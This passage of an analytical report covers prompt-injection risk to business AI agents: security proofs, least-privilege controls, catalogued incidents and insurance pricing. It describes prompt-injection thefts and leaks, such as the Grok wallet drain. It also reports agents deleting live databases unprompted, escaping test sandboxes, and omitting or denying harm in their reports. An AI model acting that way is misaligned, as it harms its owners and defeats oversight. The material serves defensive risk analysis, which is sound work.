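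Deriving an agent's permissions from the request works well when somebody asks it to do something specific, such as pay a particular bill. But Email-Bot has a standing instruction from its owner to answer customers, which could be read as authorising very little or almost anything.

### What a proof can cover

No benchmark can show that every future attack will fail. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead proves security for simplified agents. The first problem is defining a leak. A calendar assistant's job may be to send its owner's free times to anyone who requests a meeting, even an attacker, so a rule that outsiders must learn nothing private would stop the assistant from doing its job.

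Dongol's solution is to compare the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. The agent counts as secure if

leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

A leak here means that an attacker can use what the agent sends to distinguish between two possible values of the private data. Sending the calendar passes the test because the reference agent would also send it in response to a genuine meeting request, but sending a password-reset code fails because the reference agent would never send one. The plan already determines what the agent may disclose, so the firm doesn't have to write a separate policy for that.

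A fence is software that, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently removes every tool an injection could call. Dongol's main theorem is that any plan behind such a fence is secure in this sense, however easily injections manipulate the model. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single tool call, and that the moment at which the model follows the injection doesn't depend on the private data or on the fence's responses.

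For leaks, this is close to a proof that Meta's one-way switch works, since the agent can't take outbound actions once it has read a stranger's text. It also has the same drawback, because Email-Bot could read a customer's message behind a fence but never answer it. This doesn't count as a failure under the definition, because the reference agent is behind the same fence and can't answer either. Dongol points out that a control that blocks everything is trivially secure, so someone must separately check that the agent still completes its work.

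Dongol also analysed 25 small example agents and compared two forms of human approval. An agent can still leak if a person approves only the use of a tool. If the person approves the exact message, the agent is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but it may still leak to one who can also time them.

The proofs don't cover harm that involves no leak, such as a deleted database or an undeserved refund. They assume that the planner made no mistakes, and they exclude tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine. They also exclude agents whose model chooses every call, including the ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks its next tool after reading each result.

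### Choosing the plan that needs the least authority

When an agent can do a task in more than one way, a firm may be able to reduce its exposure without refusing the work. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe an agent that could draft a report locally from approved records or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Even if the firm gave the second plan only the permissions it needs, it would still grant too much, because the first plan can be done without disclosing the records. They conclude that least privilege should apply to the plan as a whole.

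Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest showing the agent a price for each permission. In their example, read access costs 1 unit a minute and write access costs 3. The software multiplies these prices as the session gets closer to holding all three of the properties in Meta's rule:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the three properties already present)

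The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the software always blocks the third. Suppose the agent has to repair a program in a public repository. Requesting read and write access for 20 minutes would use (1 + 3) × 3 × 20 = 240 units. If the agent instead reads for six minutes to find the fault and then adds write access for six more, it uses 93 units, including a small penalty for the repeated request, and holds write access for less than a third as long.

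These numbers are only illustrative, and the first question on Parkinson and colleagues' research agenda is whether agents would respond to such prices. Agents evidently need some incentive to use less authority, since 6 of 11 models in a study the paper cites chose a tool with more authority than necessary in over 30 percent of cases.

Prices can help an agent choose between plans, but the protection against data theft comes from refusing to grant the third property. That refusal also blocks some legitimate work. Once a session has combined outsiders' text with private data, the agent can't move private code into a public repository unless the owner makes an exception. If every plan begins with reading a stranger's message, choosing a cheaper one won't remove the stranger's influence.

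### Acting on a customer's complaint

Suppose a customer writes that an $80 blender arrived with a cracked jug. The agent can refund the money, send a replacement, ask for a photograph or pass the complaint to an employee. The right choice depends on what the customer wrote, so a rule that never lets outsiders' text influence consequential actions would forbid the refund and the replacement. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for controls outside the model.

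The firm can still restrict what the message influences. A quarantined model reads the complaint and returns one of the four options. Ordinary software takes everything else from the firm's own records. It finds the order in the verified sender's account, refunds the purchase price to the original card, and allows one refund or replacement per order. A dishonest customer can still get $80 back, or a second blender, for an order they really placed, but shops already run this risk with human staff.

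The number of options is a poor measure of how narrow the influence is. A choice among four options carries two bits of information, but a single bit is enough to approve a million-dollar payment. A long letter that the agent merely shows to an employee carries far more information and moves no money. A more useful measure is the worst result that a message can produce:

largest loss per message = the greatest loss from wrongly choosing any permitted option

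Two days later, the customer writes again. The jug has cut her hand, and she asks the firm to pay her medical bill and to say whether other buyers have reported the same fault. None of the four options resolves her complaint, so it goes to an employee.

The firm could add an option to pay claims of up to $500, and another to summarise similar complaints. The agent would then settle more cases alone, but the largest loss per message would rise from about $80 to $500, and the summarising option would let a customer's text cause the agent to open other customers' records. An agent that could do whatever any reasonable complaint required would have no list of options, and the largest loss would be everything its permissions allow. The firm has to choose how long the list should be, because separation doesn't settle that.

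Replies that only give information are easier to protect, because software can check whether the recipient is entitled to it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a control of this kind against outsiders seeking private information. In one test, the leak rate fell from 52.2 to 0.5 percent. The agent completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent under the best alternative defence. The tests excluded prompt injection, so a firm shouldn't expect the same leak rates against it.

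The loss of completed tasks was small here, while SPA lost 24 points on single requests, mostly to its trust check. The benchmarks differ, but the results suggest that controlling who may receive data leads to far fewer lost tasks than controlling whose text may cause an action. For the complaints agent, this means questions about an order need few restrictions, while refunds and changes to records need a list.

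### The work of writing and maintaining policies

Somebody has to write and update the list, the labels and the limits. None of these papers reports how many hours this takes, or how such a control performed in a company's daily operations. Wei and Xiong, who compared 55 recent systems, say they don't measure deployed operation. Shim and colleagues came closest to doing so with a test on live Gmail and Notion services, in which leaks fell from 34.7 percent under another defence to zero.

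Li and colleagues, who designed PACE, finalized a set of policies for each benchmark before their final runs. Their results therefore show what policies fitted to a benchmark can achieve, and a firm may not do as well with policies written for its own tools.

Configuration also seems to affect the results. When PACE's designers ran FIDES on WASP, the benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attacks succeeded 24 to 40 percent of the time, more often than against an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues had reported that no WASP attacks succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES. The systems aren't identical, but a gap this large is probably partly due to how each team set up the labels and policies.

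Firms have a poor record of restricting permissions for ordinary software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. If firms seldom restrict permissions for programs that do the same thing every day, they may not do so for agents whose needs change with every task.

The workload depends on how many tools the agents use and how often those tools change. Wei and Xiong stress that a firm must recheck a tool after each new version, because its behaviour can change while its interface stays the same. Suppose a firm has 40 tools, each changes four times a year, and a review takes three hours. These numbers are invented, but they give

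40 × 4 × 3 = 480 hours a year

or roughly a quarter of one employee's time. In the decision rule, this is part of C, the cost of controls. A company whose support agent earns $600,000 a year can easily afford it, especially if other agents share the same tools. The owner of a small business who wants Email-Bot to answer the post probably can't, and would have to rely on policies supplied by a vendor.

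A model could write the policies in place of staff, as in Progent. This saves staff time but requires extra model calls, and on AgentDyn the resulting policies blocked most of the work.

### Results that would show separation

A convincing test would measure both completed work and exposure, on tasks where outsiders' text has to influence what the agent does. A company could adapt the support-inbox trial by comparing a protected agent with an unprotected one for several weeks, under strict loss caps. Its staff would write the policies before reading any complaints and record the hours spent. Hired attackers who knew the policies would keep revising their attacks against test accounts.

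The company should report results for complaints like the one about the cut hand separately from results for requests for invoice copies, because a good average can hide failures on the harder cases. It should also report the largest loss one message could have caused, since a low attack success rate is not enough if one successful attack could empty the customer database.

The trial would have to be much larger than current benchmarks. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, so a completion rate of about 65 percent has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a harmless control from one that blocks a tenth of the work. To detect a fall from 70 to 65 percent, with the same significance level and chance of detection as in the original inbox trial, each version would need about 1,370 complaints.

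If the protected agent settled nearly as many of the hard complaints as the unprotected one, with no more help from staff and a much smaller largest loss, then firms could limit their exposure in that kind of work without giving up much value. If instead the protected agent caught up only as the company added riskier options to its list, data-flow controls would still let a firm set its exposure precisely, but with each reduction the agent could do less of the work.

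## What attacks and mistakes have cost so far

How much work a firm should give up to reduce its exposure depends partly on the losses agents have caused their owners so far. Critics of broad permissions expect a very expensive theft. In September 2025, Willison told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and he worried that people wouldn't take prompt injection seriously until it happened. Firms that deploy agents can reply that it still hasn't happened. Cat Wu of Anthropic went further in the summer of 2026, saying of Claude Code's auto mode that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

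Willison's statement still seems to hold in December 2026. Nobody appears to have publicly reported a theft of millions of dollars through prompt injection, and the best-documented criminal case involved at most about $200,000. Criminals have made far more from AI in other ways. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), the FBI logged $893 million of AI-enabled fraud in the US last year, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million to a fraud in which everyone except the victim was a deepfake and no agent was hijacked.

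### Three leaks that researchers found

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Copilot had the lethal trifecta because it could read private files, take in email from anyone and make requests to outside addresses. The flaw put at risk anything Copilot could read for the targeted employee. The AI vendor Airia calls it the first major "zero-click" flaw of its kind in a widely used business product, meaning the victim didn't have to open a link. No one is known to have stolen data this way. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025.

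Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security demonstrated ForcedLeak, also from 2025, which was the leak through an expired Salesforce domain described earlier. It affected Agentforce, which employees can ask about sales leads. The agent could read the company's lead records, read text that strangers had typed into a public web form, and load images. Salesforce blocked that route.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork does office work with a user's files. The flaw mentioned earlier, which could leak those files through the agent's emails to its own user, became public in May 2026. The agent could send these emails without approval, and they could load images from outside sites. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create links that let anyone who has them download a file, so an attacker who obtained such links could have taken whole documents. Willison mentions neither a theft nor a fix in his account.

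These flaws were embarrassing for Microsoft and Salesforce, but as far as anyone has reported, no customer lost data to a criminal.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

Bankr trades cryptocurrency for people who send it instructions on X. It automatically created a wallet for every X account that interacted with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. Grok read posts from strangers, and its own posts could make Bankr move money, so the two systems together held all three permissions.

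In May 2026 an attacker got Grok to relay a disguised instruction to Bankr, which then sent the attacker three billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB. The attacker had earlier expanded the agent's permissions by sending its wallet a membership token that switched on Bankr's full transfer features.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) estimates the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts it at about $200,000. Bankr says about 80 percent of the money came back, which would leave a loss of $30,000 to $40,000. A group from the DRB community disputes Bankr's account and says the attacker offered to return the money only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details.

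An earlier version of Bankr ignored Grok's replies to stop one model from passing prompt injections to another, but the developers dropped this safeguard when they rewrote the software. After the theft, they restored a stricter version. They also added optional limits on who can use an account's keys and a setting that disables actions triggered by replies on X. Vendors usually respond to a leak by blocking the route the data took out, but a trading service has to keep making transfers, so Bankr restricted untrusted content instead.

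The case shows that criminals will use prompt injection when an agent can hand over something they can sell within minutes. It is a weak precedent for ordinary businesses, because nobody at xAI managed the wallet and a company would presumably guard its own money more carefully.

SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* reports that the security firm Zscaler found two campaigns that used malicious websites to try to make agents send payments or trust a fake cryptocurrency platform. The article gives no figure for losses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected 15,300 injected prompts from live websites.

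Legitimate companies can plant these prompts too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as part of its measures against abuse, sent agents prompts that asked for data from their users' computers. After the practice became public, the company said it would stop. A firm that treats well-known companies' websites as trusted content could have let those prompts through.

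### Losses without an attacker

In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and backups in nine seconds. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus in the programming tool Cursor was supposed to be working in a test environment. When it ran into a credential problem, it sent a command that deleted the live data, without being told to. Infosecurity Magazine blames an access token with too many permissions.

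The rental businesses couldn't see their reservations or customer records, and recovery took more than two days. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) adds that PocketOS had to rely partly on a three-month-old copy and permanently lost some recent data. Neither account estimates the financial cost. A firm can normally restore accidentally deleted data from backups, but here the agent could delete the backups too.

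The largest loss with a dollar figure also seems to have been a mistake. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a post by the maker of a security tool, describes Lobstar Wilde, an agent that traded joke cryptocurrencies. In February 2026, the agent gave away tokens worth about $250,000 after a stranger posted a hard-luck story on X. The tokens' value rose to about $441,000 over the next few days. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a loss without an attacker, apparently caused by an amount in the wrong unit.

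Halamish and Tokarev, of the data security company Cyera, have published the best-known collection of such cases. They started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, AI safety research, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they considered verified and relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

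The figure of 188 is not fully reliable. Halamish and Tokarev define it in one place as cases where an agent directly harmed an organisation with no attacker involved, and in another as cases that involved a company's live systems. Their three categories add up to 218. The collection includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and a Sears chatbot whose records were publicly accessible because of a misconfigured database, not because of anything an agent did. Three cases describe a $47,000 bill for an agent stuck in a loop, and some may be retellings of the same story.

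Cyera also profits from concern about these failures. Two months later, *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) presented the company's new product, Agent Guardian, as a way to address agents that cause harm by themselves.

Even so, the collection shows what kinds of harm are common. Deleted data and code are the largest group, with 65 cases, while only 19 cases are mainly financial. The severity varies widely. In one case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated part of a live system, and a cost-analysis service went down for about 13 hours. In another, Claude Code moved about $1,400 between two of a user's wallets. The user hadn't asked for the transfer but still had the money.

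Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University applied stricter rules and reached a similar conclusion. They compared each report with the most detailed source they could find, corrected 76 of 253 records and found two that the sources contradicted. One was a headline blaming an agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster attributed the deletion to human error. The 199 incidents that met their criteria were first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and 72 of them caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection.

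Language models assigned these labels. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents, its labels differed for six of them on whether there was an attacker. That could change the 62 slightly but not the overall pattern.

The known dollar losses from AI agents are all small compared with those from an ordinary large breach. *Nobody's Rogue Agent* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of the toy company Hasbro, where attackers got in through an employee's account. The breach cost about $25 million in lost revenue and $11 million in expenses, around 200 times the value of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet. This is one case, chosen because it was costly, so it doesn't show which kind of attack is more likely.

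### Which losses the three-permission test would have flagged

A firm can test an agent by checking whether it holds all three permissions without supervision. The table shows the result for each of the six cases.

| Case | Private data or sensitive system | Untrusted content | Outbound action | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Company emails and documents | Inbound email | Requests to outside addresses | Yes |
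| ForcedLeak | Sales leads | Public web form | Loading images | Yes |
| Copilot Cowork | OneDrive files | Outsiders' files or messages | Emails that load images | Yes |
| Grok and Bankr | A funded wallet | Posts on X | Transfers | Yes |
| Lobstar Wilde | A funded wallet | Posts on X | Transfers | Yes |
| PocketOS | Live database and backups | None reported | Deleting data | No |

The theft from Grok's wallet shows why the exact wording of the test matters. Willison's lethal trifecta covers the theft of private data, but this attacker took money. A reviewer who checked only for private data could have approved the arrangement. So could one who reviewed Grok and Bankr separately, because the danger came from connecting them.

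PocketOS would have passed the test on the known facts. If its coding agent could also read the web, as many can, a reviewer would have flagged it, but cutting off the web would not have helped. A token that worked only in the test environment would have saved the database, and backups that the agent couldn't reach would have made the deletion much less serious. The test also misses agents that get stuck in a loop and run up huge bills, which can happen without private data or a stranger's text. A spending limit is the obvious remedy for that.

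Agents can also have access that nobody meant to give them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes incidents disclosed in July and August in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems during testing. The developers of OpenAI's test had tried to isolate the models from the internet, so a review of the intended permissions would have found little wrong. The affected organisations couldn't have prevented this by restricting their own agents.

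The test also flags many agents that have never caused a loss, including every personal agent that reads its owner's email and can reply. It shows where theft is possible, but a firm still needs to know how likely it is.

### Why the losses are hard to count

Most of what is known about prompt injection comes from security researchers. Of the 199 incidents in Wang, Alam and colleagues' catalogue, 89 were demonstrations by researchers on real products, and 76 of those used prompt injection. The gap between 76 demonstrations and two harmful attacks could mean that criminals have found easier ways to make money. It could also mean that successful attacks have stayed hidden, because thieves want secrecy where researchers want credit. Some demonstrations are also out of date, since current models resisted most published exploits in laboratory replays.

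Victims are much more likely to notice a mistake than a theft, which probably makes mistakes look more dominant than they are. PocketOS's customers knew within hours that their reservations were gone, but a mailbox looks the same after a thief has copied it. India's cyber security agency has warned that agents accessed confidential corporate data without detection (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns*). The intrusion at one of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered remained undetected for months.

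An owner can't rely on an agent to report harm it has caused. When Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated incidents and ran current models on them, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

Even a firm that notices a breach may not learn its cause. WorkOS, which sells tools to software developers, detected bulk copying of customer records on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the company linked the copying to an AI agent a week later, after a security researcher came forward to say that an agent had escaped from a test. Without the researcher's account, WorkOS might still be treating the incident as an ordinary break-in.

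Halamish and Tokarev think that leaks of secrets and poor access controls are heavily underreported, because a firm can fix them quietly when there is no visible damage. They have a commercial reason to believe in a large hidden problem, but their explanation is plausible. It applies less to very large thefts, because a company that loses tens of millions of dollars usually has to tell investors, and its customers or employees may sue. The lack of known multi-million-dollar thefts is therefore better evidence that none have happened than the lack of known small thefts is.

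It still isn't strong evidence, because there have been so few harmful attacks of any size. Cyentia found that about 10 percent of ordinary cyber events cost more than $20 million. If the same were true of successful prompt injections, the chance that two cases would include none that large is

0.9² = 81 percent

So two modest losses are what one would expect to see even if the third could be ruinous.

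### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how many agents are running, how many hold all three permissions or how many actions they take. Without those numbers, a count of incidents can't give the risk to any one agent:

reported cases = agents running × harmful cases per agent × share noticed × share disclosed

A rise in any of the four could increase the number of reports. Wang, Alam and colleagues' catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59, about 1.4 times as many per month. If reporting habits stayed the same and the number of agents grew sevenfold, each agent was about as likely to cause harm by mistake as before, and attacks per agent fell by about four fifths. If the number of agents only doubled, mistakes per agent more than tripled.

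The number of exposed agents matters just as much to a single firm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that victims notice half of all harmful prompt injections and disclose one in 20 of those they notice. The two known cases would then imply about 80 in total over 22 months, or 44 a year. If 100,000 agents held all three permissions, each would have about a 0.04 percent chance of a harmful injection per year. If only 360 did, the chance would be about 12 percent, the level at which letting the support agent in the earlier worked example send its own replies stops being worthwhile.

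For agents in general, the larger number is surely closer to the truth, since more than a million people a month connect agents to Atlassian's products alone. But the company in the example needs the figure for unsupervised agents that answer strangers and can open valuable customer records, and there may not be many of those yet. If attackers have had few such targets, the small number of thefts so far is a poor basis for predicting what will happen once there are more targets.

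### Data that would settle the question

Mandatory incident reports would help most with losses that firms notice and keep to themselves. Some reports already reach regulators. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and got access to personal data. That agent was an outside intruder, not one the victim had deployed. A regulator that counted both kinds of incident as "AI breaches" would learn little about the three permissions. And a data protection agency may never hear about a drained company wallet or a $47,000 computing bill.

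A useful incident report would state which permissions the agent held, whether an outsider's text influenced it, what the firm lost and how long the problem went unnoticed. It should also identify the model and include the tool results from just before the harmful action, which public reports seldom do. Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. In 51 of them, the harm didn't occur at first, and 11 of those 51 needed a product detail that the original report had left out. Reports should also cover near misses, because they are far more common than disasters.

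Insurers could supply the denominator, since they know how many policies they have sold as well as how many claims they have paid. Suppose an insurer surveyed its customers and found 10,000 who ran an agent with all three permissions and no supervision. If none of them had a theft in a year, the yearly rate would be below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that thefts were independent. They may not be, because many agents share a model, so several years without a theft would be more convincing than one. Claims data would also omit any loss that the policy doesn't cover.

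Neither source would reveal thefts that the victim never noticed. To find those, auditors would have to examine the logs of a random sample of agents for outbound actions that the owner's request doesn't explain. Firms could also plant fake customer records where their agents can read them and watch for attempts to use those records. If auditors checked 3,000 agents for a year and would have caught any theft, finding none would put the yearly rate below about 0.1 percent. The sample would have to come from agents with access to something worth stealing, because finding no thefts among agents that only edit public code would not help a company with 100,000 customer records estimate its risk.

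## Whether insurers and contracts put a price on the risk

A firm that accepts exposure as a business cost needs a rough estimate of that cost, but too few losses have been recorded for most firms to make one. An insurer could make it for them. If premiums fell whenever a firm withheld a permission or capped what an agent could lose, managers could compare the saving with the value of the permission. If insurers only accept or refuse agents, a careful firm pays the same as a careless one, and the premium doesn't help managers choose permissions.

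Since the start of 2026, many US insurers have sought approval to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, while a smaller group has been selling policies that expressly cover them.

### How an insurer sets a premium

An insurer starts with the claims it expects to pay, then adds its expenses and the cost of keeping money in reserve for bad years:

premium = frequency × severity + expenses + cost of reserves

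Frequency is the number of claims per insured firm per year, and severity is the average cost of a claim.

Insurers normally estimate frequency from past claims. A traditional actuarial standard asks for enough claims to give a 90 percent chance that the estimate is within 5 percent of the true frequency:

(1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

If 1 percent of insured firms made a claim each year, an insurer would need a year of records from about 108,000 firms to price the risk reliably from past claims. No insurer appears to have records on anything like that scale for agents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no published claims history for any AI policy it examined. Two prominent providers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had less than two years' experience. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first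 loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which firms that merely use AI barely appear.

Insurers often price new risks with far less data than the standard requires. But past frequency is a poor guide when attackers can adapt, and an insurer that doesn't trust its estimate will charge extra or refuse cover. Mosaic, which insures AI-enhanced software, declined to cover language models in 2025 and called their outputs "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*.

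Severity is easier to estimate because it depends largely on the agent's permissions. If a firm has capped what its agent can lose, an underwriter (who decides whether to insure a risk and at what price) can work from the cap without knowing anything about prompt injection. Without such limits, an agent can repeat one error very quickly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes a run of faulty products before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims.

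### Claims that arrive together

Insurance works best when claims are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a given year is less than 1 in 600, so a $20 million reserve is nearly always enough.

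Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a flaw in a model they all use. The insurer still expects to pay about $10 million in an average year. But about once every 200 years, all 1,000 firms will claim together and the insurer will owe $1 billion. If keeping money in reserve costs 5 percent a year, the premiums are very different:

| | Independent losses | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
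| Expected claims per firm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Reserve | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of the reserve per firm | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | $11,000 | $60,000 |

Few firms would pay $60,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. A real insurer would probably pass some of the risk to a reinsurer, or keep a smaller reserve and accept some chance of going bankrupt. But if firms want a guarantee of payment, somebody has to hold enough money to cover the claims.

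Leung and colleagues think dependence on a few model providers is the only new problem that AI poses for insurance. An executive at the insurance broker Aon made the same point to the Financial Times, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The executive thought the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

Some insurers have responded by excluding any event in which one AI failure affects many customers. In the example, the exclusion would halve expected claims to $5,000 per firm and lower the premium to about $6,000, even with the $20 million reserve. But it would leave firms uninsured against the shared flaw.

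Leung and colleagues compare several ways of covering these losses. They expect firms to spread their work across several models first, and then to form insurance pools that the members own. Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, who lose their money if a specified event occurs, such as a hurricane of a given strength. Nobody has agreed on a comparable trigger for AI, because an outage at a model provider may have little to do with how much its customers lose. A government guarantee could cover the largest losses, but Leung and colleagues think it is the least likely option to arrive soon, since no AI disaster has yet forced a government to consider one.

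They also rate the lethal trifecta against six conditions for insurability. They judge that losses are independent between firms and limited in size, but they have doubts about whether losses are random, whether anyone can estimate them, whether the premium would be affordable, and whether insured firms would take more risks. Their rating on independence seems too generous, given how many agents share a model. They conclude that a firm should remove one part of the trifecta before it relies on insurance.

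### The exclusions for general liability policies

Most US businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a firm injures somebody, damages their property or harms them in certain other ways, such as by defamation. For years these policies didn't mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for losses they had never priced. Lawyers call this "silent AI".

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which many US insurers base their policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

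- *CG 40 47* excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation).
- *CG 40 48* excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- *CG 35 08* excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and completed work.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An agent built on a language model fits this definition whatever its permissions. ISO's broadest exclusion form removes cover for any injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that may require only a slight connection. A researcher quoted in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) says a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim about the job.

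These forms matter less for theft than their publicity suggests, because a stolen payment doesn't injure anyone or damage property. They matter more if a support agent wrongly tells a customer that a faulty heater is safe to use.

It is also unclear how many policies contain generative AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 records of these exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) treats these records as policies in its headline, but they are filings, each of which might apply to thousands of customers or to none. An insurer that filed three forms in 49 states and the District of Columbia would create 150 records, so fewer than 30 such insurers could account for all 4,078.

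*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, a US association of insurance agents, explains that insurers often file a form to keep it available and then use it only for customers they consider risky. In July 2026, even the Verisk vice president who had helped write ISO's exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

### AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley

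The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. The insurers' positions differ considerably.

AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would probably become more common. But PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* reports that AIG told the Financial Times it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at that time. By April 2026, according to Rosanes, AIG had filed to adopt the ISO forms or its own equivalents. The filing gives AIG the option of using these forms, but doesn't show that it has used them.

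Even less is known about Great American. Big "I" lists it among the insurers that filed the most forms in early 2026. Leung and colleagues relied on press summaries for both Great American and AIG because states don't always make the forms public.

W. R. Berkley's exclusion, the broadest of the three, bars claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Berkley designed it for policies that cover claims against a company's directors, claims of professional error, and claims over the management of employee benefits. The exclusion also extends to demands that a company investigate or respond to the effects of AI, according to text quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkley has introduced such exclusions, but not how many policies contain them.

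Wording like Berkley's applies equally to an agent that only sorts the owner's files and one that reads strangers' mail and pays invoices, so a firm gains nothing from the insurer by withholding a permission.

Insurers have a reasonable defence for excluding AI. Joe Lam, a vice president at Verisk, argues that if underwriters couldn't exclude a risk they don't understand, they might refuse to insure the customer at all. A bakery that uses AI to write advertisements, for example, is better off with a policy that excludes AI than with no policy.

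Others think that broad exclusions go too far. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should reward good risk management instead of excluding AI. Analysts at Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, predict that some insurers will keep blanket exclusions while others restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and can audit. Restoring cover on those terms would reward firms for keeping good records of their agents, but not necessarily for giving them fewer permissions.

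### Policies that expressly cover agents

PYMNTS names Munich Re and the startups Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker as sellers of separate AI liability policies. The policies' limits, the most they will pay, range from $2 million to $50 million. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its own standard for agents.

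Premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. These figures can't show whether safer agents cost less to insure, because most of the range could come from the size of the firm and the limit it chose. If one firm paid $500 for a $2 million limit and another paid $500,000 for a $50 million limit, the first would pay 0.025 percent of its limit and the second 1 percent. That fortyfold difference would be interesting, but nobody has published which premiums go with which limits or permissions.

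The newest policies more closely match the risks that agents create. Cowbell launched one in November 2026 for small and medium-sized US businesses. It covers an agent that acts without a required approval, exposes data or is manipulated by an attacker. It can also cover direct losses from payments and runaway bills from an agent stuck in a loop. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), Cowbell's underwriters assess how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority the tools have and what controls govern them.

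Cyber insurers are becoming interested in similar questions. According to the risk analysis firm CyberCube, they are watching whether agents have only the privileges they need, whether safeguards apply before high-impact actions, and whether the company using the agents can detect and respond to abnormal behaviour (Snape, in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*).

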